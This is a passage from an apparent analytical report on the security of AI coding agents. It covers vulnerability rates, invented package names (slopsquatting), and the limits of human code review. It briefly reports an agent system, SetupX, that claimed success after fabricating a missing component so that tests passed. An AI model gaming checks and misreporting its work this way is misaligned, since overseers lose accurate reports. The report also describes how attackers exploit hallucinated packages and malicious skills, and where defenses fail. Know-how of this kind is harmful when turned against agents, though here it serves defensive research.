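*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares agents with people on ordinary work. It covers 37,623 GitHub pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five products (OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened 33,596 of them. People opened the other 4,027, in repositories where agents were also working.

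Kraishan searched the lines added in each pull request for patterns that often indicate a vulnerability, such as a password written directly into the code. Engineers call these patterns "smells" because they may be harmless. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Much of the difference came from exposed passwords and other credentials, which appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the people's. No kind of smell was clearly more common in the agents' code.

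The rate varied widely between products. Cursor had smells in 1.6% of its pull requests and Codex in 2.5%, but Claude Code had them in 9.5%, about twice the human rate. Claude Code's pull requests were much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people, and a larger change has more places where a smell can occur. Per line of code, the difference between each product and people was negligible.

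Kraishan then followed the merged changes for 90 days to see how many the projects reverted. They reverted 11.5% of the changes made by people, 6.1% of those by Codex, 10.5% by Claude Code, 11.4% by Cursor, 12.5% by Copilot and 14.5% by Devin. Only the rates for Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain. Codex opened nearly two-thirds of the agents' pull requests, so any average across the agents in this study mostly reflects Codex.

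This is the best evidence here for the claim that agents match people, but it has several weaknesses:

- **Detection.** The search for smells covered 8,933 pull requests in three languages, and only about 56 of the people's had one. It could not have found a missing check like the one on the web shop's invoice page.
- **Reverts.** Teams undo changes for many reasons besides security, and they often repair a flaw without a formal revert. A flaw that stays hidden for more than 90 days, as the one behind Microsoft's November outage did, would not count.
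- **Choice of work.** People decide which jobs to give an agent, and may choose small, well-defined ones. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the repositories that supplied the human ones, so the projects differ as well.
- **Age.** The agents date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones are more capable, but people also trust them with harder work.

All the projects were public and fairly popular, so the results may not hold for a company's private code, which has fewer outside readers.

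Older studies were less favorable to AI. Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable in situations where security mattered. In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people who did not. The AI Downside notes that the people who used the assistant also felt more confident about their code. Kraishan points out that another experiment from the same period had partly conflicting results. All of these studies tested assistants that suggested code to a programmer and ran on models that are now several generations old.

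### Vulnerabilities traced to AI

Another approach is to start with vulnerabilities that have already reached users and work backward. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* does this with CVEs, the entries in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities. According to AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours*, the Radar traces each vulnerability to the change that introduced it, then looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a bot's email address or a line naming the tool as co-author.

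Between May 2025 and March 24, 2026, the Radar found 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI-written code, including 43 of high or critical severity. One was in OpenClaw, an AI agent program that was supposed to accept commands only from users on an approved list. The program checked the list against display names, which users can change, so an attacker could gain access by copying an approved user's ID into their display name.

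Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count of these vulnerabilities rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. But the use of coding agents was also rising, and more people may have been looking for flaws. The figures don't account for how much AI-written code exists, so they can't show whether that code was becoming less secure.

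The Radar's counts are also too low. It scanned 46,831 security advisories, and AI likely wrote some of the vulnerable code that it did not attribute to AI. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the true number of AI-written vulnerabilities is probably five to ten times higher. OpenClaw alone has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but its developers left clear traces of AI in only about 20 cases. The Radar shows that AI-written vulnerabilities get past the checks and into real products, but not whether they do so more often than human-written ones.

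### Why the results differ

The failure rates of 44% in Veracode's July test and 2.9% in Kraishan's study could both be accurate because they measure different things. Veracode measures how often a model chooses badly when a task offers an insecure option, while Kraishan measures how often an ordinary change contains a suspicious pattern, and most changes offer few opportunities for one. If, to use an invented figure, one change in 15 involved a choice like Veracode's, and agents got it wrong 44% of the time, then 2.9% of all changes would be flawed. The comparison is inexact because the two studies look for partly different flaws.

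The rate a study finds depends just as much on which pull requests it selects. Two other studies used AIDev, the public collection of agents' work that Kraishan also used. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, selected 675 pull requests that concerned security and scanned the code before and after each one. Of these, 15.4% introduced at least one new warning. More than a third of the warnings were about inefficient text searches that an attacker could use to slow a program down, a flaw that Kraishan did not look for. Changes to security features also tend to involve dangerous operations, so a higher rate is unsurprising.

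In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) ran the same scanner on 4,762 pull requests that nobody had discussed and found that 98.53% made no net difference to the number of vulnerabilities. This can hide problems, because a pull request that removes one flaw and adds another counts as no difference. Almost all of these pull requests came from Codex, and all were in Python. The same collection of agents' work can yield a figure of about 1.5%, 3% or 15%, depending on which changes researchers select and what they count. Only Kraishan's figure comes with a human figure for comparison.

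Results also depend on how researchers look for flaws. Static analysis and pattern searches can overcount because they flag some safe code. A successful attack proves a flaw is real, but this method can undercount because researchers can only try the attacks they have thought of. In live projects, people may also have improved the results by describing the job carefully, correcting the agent or abandoning a bad attempt before opening a pull request. Laboratory tests usually leave out that help, so they better reflect a team that delegates heavily and reads little of the code.

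The evidence therefore partly supports the low-risk view for routine changes, where agents from 2024 and 2025 were roughly as safe as people working on the same kind of project. It gives much less support for login systems, payments and other code where an insecure option is always readily available. For that code, agents often fail in laboratory tests, and none of these studies gave current agents and professional programmers the same tasks.

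### More changes at the same quality

If risk means total loss, the volume of changes matters as well as their quality. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year and 2% of them contain a vulnerability, which is 20 flaws. If agents help it make 3,000 changes of the same quality, it gets 60 flaws. If the company's checks catch 90% of flaws, the number that reach users rises from 2 to 6. If reviewers have less time for each change and the checks catch only 80%, the number rises to 12, six times the original.

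Better code may not be enough to offset an increase in the number of changes. At the rates Kraishan found, 1,000 human changes would include 46 with a smell, while 3,000 changes by agents would include 87. A company that switched to agents would have as many changes with a smell as before once it made about 59% more changes. The same applies when models improve. Between July and October, the share of Veracode's tasks with a flaw fell from 44% to 38%, but a team that wrote 16% more code of that kind would have had as many flawed results as before. At Anthropic, the number of changes merged each day rose about twelvefold between May and September, so the share with a flaw would have to fall by more than 90% to keep the total constant.

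Some of the extra changes carry less risk, however, because they are tests, documentation or internal tools that no attacker can reach. Agents can also remove old vulnerabilities, and an attacker can exploit only the flaws that are still open. The number open at any time is roughly the number introduced each year multiplied by the average number of years each stays open. A company that introduces 20 flaws a year and takes six months to repair each has about 10 open at once. If it introduced 60 a year, it would have to repair each in two months to keep the number at about 10. It would need to find flaws three times as fast, and also find any copies, because an agent that reads a remaining copy may write the flaw again.

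## Software packages that the model invents

Coding agents sometimes try to install packages that do not exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation brings in the attacker's code, an attack called slopsquatting. Otherwise the installation fails and does little harm. Models still invent a few percent of the package names they mention, but so far people have registered only about 1% of the invented names. Ordinary controls can prevent most of the danger if a company enforces them outside the model.

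### How a program gets its packages

The web shop's project lists the packages it uses, such as the one that produces PDF invoices, in a file called a manifest. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes two ways for an agent to add a package. The agent can type the name and version into the manifest, or run a command such as `npm install`, which updates the manifest automatically. A program called a package manager then looks for that exact name in a public registry and downloads the files. It also downloads whatever the new package depends on, so one line in the manifest can bring in dozens of packages that nobody on the team chose.

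Registries do little to keep out malicious packages. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Many packages can run a script during installation, so a malicious one can immediately try to steal passwords and access keys.

### Why models invent plausible names

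Unless a model looks a package up, it writes the name from patterns in its training data. This works well for popular packages, which appear often in that data. When the model has not learned of a package that fits the task, it may invent a plausible name for one. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, describes a developer who asked how to connect a Node.js program to the OrientDB database, an uncommon combination with no obvious package. The model made up package names instead of responding that it had no answer.

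Some invented names merge two real ones. The tool `jscodeshift` rewrites code automatically, and `react-codemod` does similar work for React, a popular system for building web pages. A model combined their names into `react-codeshift`, a package that did not exist.

Models invent other package names by applying a naming convention where it doesn't hold. Programs built with Ember, another web framework, refer to its parts by names such as `@ember/service`. Many npm packages have names of this form, so models tell people to install `@ember/service`, although it comes inside Ember's main package. Models also use package names from the wrong programming language. Durnas reports that 8.7% of the Python package names that models invented belonged to real JavaScript packages.

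Different companies' models often invent the same package names. Churilov suggests this happens because the models train on the same public tutorials and posts, which often call packages by informal names, and apply the same conventions too broadly. If so, better training at one company would not remove the shared names from the others' models.

### How often models invent packages

The usual baseline for how often models invent packages comes from models of 2023 and 2024. *We Have a Package for You!*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, examined 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. Together, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

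Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They produced 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked the suspicious names against the live registries and published lower figures that replace those in earlier versions of the study. The earlier versions had counted some correct code as errors because a Python package's name in the code can differ from its name in the registry. For example, `import yaml` needs the package PyYAML.

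By the corrected count, the models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. Invented names appeared in a smaller share of answers, 2.2% to 3.4%, because the models averaged fewer than one package per answer. All five models had 104 invented names in common.

The best of these models did no better than the best one in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.59%. That is evidence against waiting for better models to solve the problem, although DeepSeek's open model no longer did much worse than the commercial ones. The newer models may also have been trained on the old prompts, which would make their rates look too low. However, all five models are now at least a generation old, and they did not look up package names before answering, which agents can do.

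Within about six months, people had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 different names the models invented. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22. Researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them, so a registration alone does not show bad intent. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed them.

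Churilov's list of the names that all five models invented was public by mistake for six months, but this did not appear to attract registrations. People registered 1 of the 104 names on the current version of that list and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. With so few registrations, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

### A rough estimate of the exposure

Suppose that a company's staff and agents ask models for code 100,000 times a year, and that Churilov's rates apply:

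100,000 answers × 3% with an invented name × 1.1% of names registered × 1/25 known to be malicious ≈ 1.3

About one answer a year would then name a package known to contain malware. Such an answer could lead to a break-in only if someone installed the package before the registry removed it.

The calculation treats every invented name as equally common, but some appear far more often than others. The 104 shared names were less than 5% of the distinct names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. Shared names appeared about 26 times each on average, compared with 1.7 times for the others. At those rates, if an attacker registered a typical shared name, it would come up about 13 times in the company's 100,000 answers, compared with about once for one of the other names.

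The figure of 1 in 25 is also a minimum, because Churilov did not inspect 22 of the registered packages. If all 22 were malicious, the estimate would rise from 1.3 to about 30.

The prompts also asked for new code, while agents often work on programs that already have the packages they need. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests by agents added a new package. Those pull requests added 2,128 packages in total, and at that rate 100,000 pull requests would add about 8,000. If models invented 4% of those names and the other assumptions stayed the same, the estimate would fall to 0.14 malicious names a year, or about one every seven years. But a pull request shows only the packages that the agent kept. The agent may have installed and discarded others, and installing one malicious package is enough to do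 damage.

The estimate would be even lower for agents that check the registry first. It can't be compared with a human rate, because none of these studies gave programmers the same tasks. People do mistype package names, and attackers have exploited this for years by registering common misspellings. Invented packages are therefore probably a small part of an organization's total expected loss. They matter more to the worst case, because a single installation could expose every password and key on the machine.

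### How one invented name spread

The best-documented case is `react-codeshift`. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces it to a batch of 47 agent skills that someone added to a GitHub project in October 2025. Agent skills are files of instructions for an agent on how to do a particular job. A language model had written these, apparently without human review, and at least two of them included instructions to download and run the package.

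Other people copied the project, and by January 2026 the instruction appeared in 237 repositories. Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, then registered the name with an empty package so that an attacker could not take it. New packages that nobody uses typically get 60 to 100 downloads on their first day, from automatic scanners and mirrors, and then none. This one kept getting one to four a day.

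Eriksen concludes that agents were following the instructions. That is plausible, but the download counts don't identify who downloaded the package, and the chart covers less than a week. None of the 237 repositories was a major project, and nobody was harmed. Still, the case reveals a danger that the estimate leaves out. Once an invented name is in a file that people copy, agents can keep requesting it even if no model invents it again.

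An earlier test drew far more downloads. In 2024, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models often recommended a nonexistent Python package called `huggingface-cli`, and he uploaded an empty package under that name. According to Durnas, it had more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months, and the Chinese company Alibaba had copied the faulty installation command into one of its public projects.

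Both packages were harmless. Durnas also describes a malicious one, `unused-imports`, whose name resembles that of a real tool, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. The malicious package was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February, but nobody has shown that its creator chose the name because models suggest it. Aikido, which published the articles by Eriksen and Durnas, sells protection against such packages.

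### Invented repositories and skills

Models also invent the addresses of code projects. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, gave six models the names of 15 GitHub projects and asked for the command to download each one. A correct command had to include the project's owner, which the models had to supply. The models gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects created in 2025, but only 0.9% of the time for five famous projects from 2018 or earlier.

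The researchers attribute the gap to training data, which probably included the old projects but few of the new ones. Models are therefore least reliable about the newest tools, which developers may be keen to try. A wrong address is dangerous when a stranger could claim it, as was true in 27% of the answers about recent projects.

In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests for agent skill recommendations to 12 systems and checked the suggested names against public registries and GitHub. On average, 36.0% of the distinct names from models used on their own and 36.9% of those from agents did not exist. The rates ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%.

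These rates are not directly comparable with Churilov's. Yuan and colleagues count each name once, however often a system suggests it, while Churilov counts every mention. Most of the models had also finished training before Anthropic published the standard for skills in December 2025. Even so, the results suggest that the problem is larger for new kinds of component than for ordinary packages. A malicious skill can also give the agent instructions directly, which is a form of prompt injection.

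### Whether agents check before they install

Supporters of delegation can reply that these rates mostly come from models answering from memory, while an agent can look a name up. Several results support them. Park, in *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, found that coding agents invented roughly half as many packages as models without tools. An agent with live search and documentation tools invented the fewest. But Park tested the agents on only ten tasks, selected because the models had done worst on them, and some of the tasks asked for libraries that did not exist.

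In *An AI skill for skeptical dependency management* (2026), a developer reports that Claude confidently suggested Ruby packages that did not exist. After the developer installed a skill for handling packages, the agent checked the registry before recommending anything.

Current agents often do this without a reminder. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60 programming tasks and recorded which package versions they chose. For PyPI and npm, neither agent chose an outdated version, mainly because both used commands that query the registry. GitHub Actions, a system of reusable automation steps, has no such command, so both agents relied on memory and wrote an outdated version every time. The experiment measured outdated versions, but a lookup that finds the latest version also reveals when a package is missing. The tasks were built around very popular packages,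 so the agents were unlikely to invent any.

An agent with a search tool does not always use it. Spira and colleagues found that when the coding agent Cursor searched the web before downloading a project, it got the address right 93.4% of the time. It skipped the search in about a third of cases, and 99.1% of its addresses in those cases were wrong. Whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request.

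The kind of search matters too. Most of the systems that Yuan and colleagues tested could search the web, but they still invented many skills. A web search for a plausible phrase usually returns something, even if no skill has that name. When the researchers supplied entries from the skill registry instead, the share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. The systems also became less useful, since even the best-protected one named the right skill only about one time in six.

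Registry data helps small models less reliably. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open models in four programming languages. Supplying package information reduced the rate of invented packages in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. When the prompts contained made-up names, the rate rose by as much as 45 percentage points. Results for the leading agents may therefore not apply to a company that runs a small model on its own machines.

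### What each defense leaves open

The simplest defense is an existence check, which blocks any package that is not in the registry. It works best as a separate program that the model cannot skip. Sharma and colleagues built one, called YUL, that inspects changes to the manifest before the agent can save them. When they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, the agent tried to do so, but YUL blocked the change.

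Checking that a package exists prevents failed installations and keeps invented names out of files where they might become dangerous later. But an invented name passes the check as soon as an attacker registers it. Park warns that a successful lookup can therefore give false reassurance. Durnas recommends also checking who published the package and when. Other tools compare packages with a database of known malware, which helps only after someone has reported the package.

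An approved list is stronger because it allows only packages the company has already vetted, so it blocks an invented name even if an attacker has registered it. The list still depends on whoever approves additions, and a busy reviewer may accept a plausible name without investigating it. An approved package can also turn malicious if an attacker takes over its owner's account.

An agent that is blocked from installing a package may also work around its absence. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes an automated system, SetupX, that reported success even though the tests passed only because its agent had fabricated a missing component. In such a case, the company would have kept out a stranger's package but would be relying on a false test result.

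A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect ones, and usually a digital fingerprint of each. The build machine can then install the same files that the team tested. This prevents later substitutions, but if an agent adds a package that is already malicious, the lockfile will keep it in the project. An agent that can regenerate the lockfile can also undo the protection against substitutions. A lockfile combined with a well-kept approved list is good evidence for the low-risk view on this point, because together they stop most invented names even if the model is unreliable.

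A private mirror is a company's own server with copies of packages. If agents can reach only the mirror, they cannot bypass the approved list by downloading from the public registry. But some mirrors automatically fetch and deliver any requested package, including an attacker's. If machines can still reach the public registry, a package manager may pick a public package with the same name as one of the company's internal packages. Churilov notes that a researcher demonstrated this problem in 2021.

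Companies can also set a minimum age for packages, so that agents cannot install anything published in the past week, for example. This gives registries and security companies time to find malware. An attacker can still register a name and wait, and this works for slopsquatting because models may suggest the same name for months. A waiting period also delays fixes for known vulnerabilities. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier finding that systems with outdated packages were four times as likely to have security problems. Their tool requires the latest version, which fixes known vulnerabilities sooner but would also accept a malicious update on the day it appeared. A company can reduce this conflict by applying the waiting period to new packages and exempting urgent security fixes after someone has checked them.

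The remaining defense separates installation from execution to limit the damage when a bad package gets through. One environment downloads the packages, with installation scripts turned off and no access to passwords or keys. The agent then runs the program in a sandbox that has no internet connection, so malicious code has little to steal and no way to send it out. Some legitimate packages need their installation scripts, so the team has to make exceptions. The separation protects only the place where the agent works. If the web shop releases the invoice page with a malicious PDF package inside it, the package will run on the shop's servers, where it can read customers' invoices.

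## Whether human reviewers still catch the faults

When an agent writes both the code and its tests, a human reviewer may be the only person who looks at a change before customers use it. Laboratory research gives several reasons to expect reviewers to miss faults, especially in complex code. More encouragingly, records from hundreds of companies show that reviewers have spent more time on review and demanded more corrections since the companies adopted agents. But the records do not show what share of the faults reviewers find.

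### What a reviewer can detect

A reviewer usually sees the lines that a change adds and removes, the author's description and the results of the automatic tests. This is enough to spot a database query that pastes in a customer's text, because the mistake is in the lines shown. The missing ownership check on the web shop's invoice page is harder to spot because no line is wrong. The reviewer has to know that customers may open only their own invoices, and then notice that nothing in the change enforces this.

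Reviewers also learn little from reading code about how it behaves when it runs. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to speed up slow code. Only 11% of the fixes came with a speed test, so most reviewers had to measure the gain themselves or take it on trust. The researchers ran 30 fixes that projects had merged. Eighteen achieved the gain the agent had promised, three achieved less, and nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did with inputs that the tests did not cover. The sample is small, it includes no human fixes for comparison, and some of the projects may have merged a fix without reading it.

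Review of human-written code was often light too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found brief discussions, few reviewers and quick approvals. The fair comparison for review of agents' code is this ordinary practice, since few teams ever had a reviewer who studied every line.

### Why attention fails

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of psychological research on how people supervise machines that are usually right, much of it using simulated flight and process-control tasks. Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of error: overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it, and following the machine's advice when it is wrong. A code reviewer makes the first error if they see that every test has passed and so never ask who can open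 an invoice. They make the second if they believe an agent's incorrect comment that the login system already controls who can open it.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do on most reviewers' working days. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. Training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias, so a company cannot expect to solve the problem by telling reviewers to be careful.

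People also miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner when tools were rare. Professionals also miss more of what they rarely see. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test images into normal breast-cancer screening, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these images, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

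If code reviewers behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of faults as agents improve. Suppose an agent's share of faulty changes falls from 10% to 1%, and reviewers' miss rate rises from 16% to 30%, the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured. The share of changes with an escaped fault then falls from 1.6% to 0.3%, so the higher miss rate cancels only part of the improvement. But a company that also made more than about five times as many changes would have more escaped faults than before.

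Fatigue adds to this. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer for occasional double jumps and began to miss more of them within the first half hour. Code reviewers, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, can take breaks and reread. Reading code also takes far more reasoning than watching a pointer or searching a picture, so these studies are better evidence for the direction of the effects in code review than for their size.

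### Complex code and the AI label

Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes that included a suggested revision, which the participants could accept or reject. Some participants saw simple code and others complex code. The researchers also varied whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI, and whether the revision was correct.

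Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The researchers had expected this because complex code is tiring to follow and leaves people unsure, which makes a ready-made answer attractive. They found no statistically supported effect of the label and no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

Participants therefore did not clearly trust a revision more when it was attributed to an AI, although a simple account of automation bias would predict that they would. They were not clearly more careful with it either. The experiment might have missed a small effect, and a single revision is much smaller than a typical agent's pull request. Even so, the results give companies little reason to expect that labeling code as AI-written will make reviewers more vigilant, and better reason to keep changes simple.

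Reviewers report being more cautious with AI's work than with people's. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and asked each the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI. About 65% said they initially trusted AI's pull requests less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block a change from AI, compared with 19% for a change from a person.

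These answers describe what people believe they do, which may explain why they differ from the experiment's results. The respondents may also have been thinking of whole pull requests, where it matters who will answer questions and maintain the code. Of the respondents, 29% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of an AI-written change, about twice the share who gave it for human-written changes.

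Labels did have an effect in two smaller experiments that Rahman and colleagues describe. In one, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the supposed author was a machine. In the other, with 28 students, those who knew that a language model had written the code checked some aspects of it more thoroughly and repaired it somewhat better. Singh and colleagues had far more participants than both experiments combined, but the tasks differed, so a label might still help in some settings.

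### How much review agents' code gets in public projects

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub repositories, the same set that Kraishan studied for security. They found no recorded review for 61%. Other AI systems alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

In the repositories where the data also included human pull requests, people took part in reviewing agents' and human pull requests at nearly the same rate, 30.1% and 30.8% respectively. Subtracting those repositories from the total leaves about 24,000 agents' pull requests, and people took part in reviewing about 10% of them. Much of the overall shortage of review therefore comes from projects where the study has no human work for comparison.

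People reviewed agents' work differently from human work. In the shared repositories, 26% of the comments people left on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI system, such as an instruction to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human pull requests. A person who gives such a command has not necessarily assessed the code. Duma and colleagues also count comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as direct human review, though the people who wrote them may not have assessed the code either. But if someone read the code carefully and approved it without a comment, that would count as no review.

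Most of these pull requests date from the first half of 2025, and practice has since changed. Agarwal and colleagues tracked merged pull requests in a different set of projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for pull requests written by people, about 14%.

This trend favors the low-risk view, but the reviewer was often the developer who had launched the agent. That developer was the only person to review 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no reviewer other than their author. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if projects have begun to require a review of each change while reviewers give each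 one less attention.

Reviewers can also refuse to spend time on a change. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues report that practitioners did not reject AI pull requests outright, but wanted a limited change, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. When these were missing, practitioners were more likely to postpone the change, pass it on or reject it. The paper's 239 respondents from 31 countries are apparently the same people as in the trust study, so the two should count as one survey.

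The same paper cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. So when people do review agents' work, they seem to put more effort into it.

### What reviewers do inside companies

The best evidence about private companies is still Chen and Stratton's comparison of firms that adopted AI tools at different times. The comparison works if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials take much longer at some firms than others, for reasons unrelated to growth.

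In the paper's August 2026 version, agents increased firms' lines of code by 30%. The number of resolved issues (tasks finished and released) did not rise significantly, and the researchers ruled out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the issues became bigger. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

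A November version, which uses records up to August 2026, shows a larger increase in code and a modest rise in finished work (Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*).

| Change after adopting agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +14%, borderline significance |
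| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between code and finished products in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Successive generations of AI tools together raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Review and the time it takes to decide what to build could each explain part of this gap.

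The rise in review time and change requests may be good for safety, although it seems bad for a company that hoped to save money. After reading the November version, Woodruff withdrew the claim that most overloaded teams approve code without real scrutiny, because review at these firms had become slower and more thorough. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. On this interpretation, review has become a bottleneck because reviewers are catching the extra faults and sending them back.

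However, the number of escaped faults can rise or fall when change requests increase. Suppose reviewers send back a pull request only when they find a fault in it. If 20% of pull requests were faulty before agents arrived and reviewers caught 65% of those, they sent back 13% of all pull requests and approved another 7% that were faulty. If the code got worse and reviewers still caught 65% of faulty pull requests, but now sent back 25% of the total, about 38% would be faulty and 13.5% would get through. With 23% more pull requests, reviewers would approve 2.4 times as many faulty ones as before.

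If 40% of pull requests had been faulty all along and reviewers became stricter, they might catch 62.5% of the faulty ones instead of 32.5%. The share of pull requests they sent back would again rise from 13% to 25%, but the number of faults they missed would fall by about a third. Some firms did become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-written code after AI-generated changes caused outages.

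The steady number of bug reports makes the first of these cases less likely, at least for faults that users notice. It is weak evidence about security, because customers who can download their own invoices have no reason to suspect that strangers can download them too. Woodruff adds that the paper has no data on outages, and that firms that pay to analyze their engineers' work are probably more disciplined than most.

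Surveys suggest many reviewers approve code they only partly understand. Kerner reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of those who answered, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understand what such code is meant to do without following every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand it as thoroughly as human-written code.

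CodeRabbit, which sells AI review software, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe people cannot keep up. The respondents described their own habits, and the survey did not measure how many faults they missed. Still, their answers show how the company records and the laboratory research could both be right. A reviewer can spend longer on a change, leave more comments and still not understand the part that contains the fault. Only 22% of respondents said their organizations track the faults that reach users, so most organizations would struggle to tell whether this was happening.

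### How much code people can review

If a team produces more code but its review hours stay fixed, it must spend less time on each change, as in Woodruff's example of a team of eight, or leave some code unread. Suppose a team reads 12,000 lines a week at 300 lines an hour. If agents double the amount of code, the team must either read 600 lines an hour or leave 12,000 lines unread. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, Cohen (2006) analyzed about 2,500 reviews at the technology company Cisco. Reviewers who read more than roughly 450 lines an hour usually found fewer faults per line than average. Cohen's company sold review software, and the study could not count the faults that everyone missed.

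Skimming all of the code can still catch more faults than reading only part of it carefully. Suppose the original 12,000 lines contained 100 faults and reviewers caught 60 of them, so 40 escaped. Twice as much code of the same quality contains 200 faults. If the reviewers read a random half of it carefully, they again catch 60, but now 140 escape. If they skim everything, they do better if they catch more than 30% of the faults, half their old rate.

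A team would catch more faults by reading the riskier half than by reading a random half. If the riskier half contained 80% of the 200 faults, the team would catch 96 (60% of 160) and 104 would escape, which is still more than twice the original 40. The team would also need to know which half is riskier, and in the LeadDev survey 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

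Firms can spend more hours on review when they delegate coding to AI, and so far they have. In the November version of their paper, as Woodruff reports it, Chen and Stratton estimate that firms increased review labor by 43% and reduced coding labor by 23%. Since lines of code rose by 44%, the average firm spent almost the same review time per line as before. This is the strongest reply to the claim that delegation must lead to careless review.

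A firm can shift engineers' time from coding to review only until no coding time is left. An engineer who spends 20 hours a week writing code and 8 reviewing it could review for at most 28 hours, 3.5 times as long. That would easily cover a 44% increase in code, but not the twelvefold increase in merged changes at Anthropic. Companies that delegate on that scale have to leave much of the code to automatic checks.

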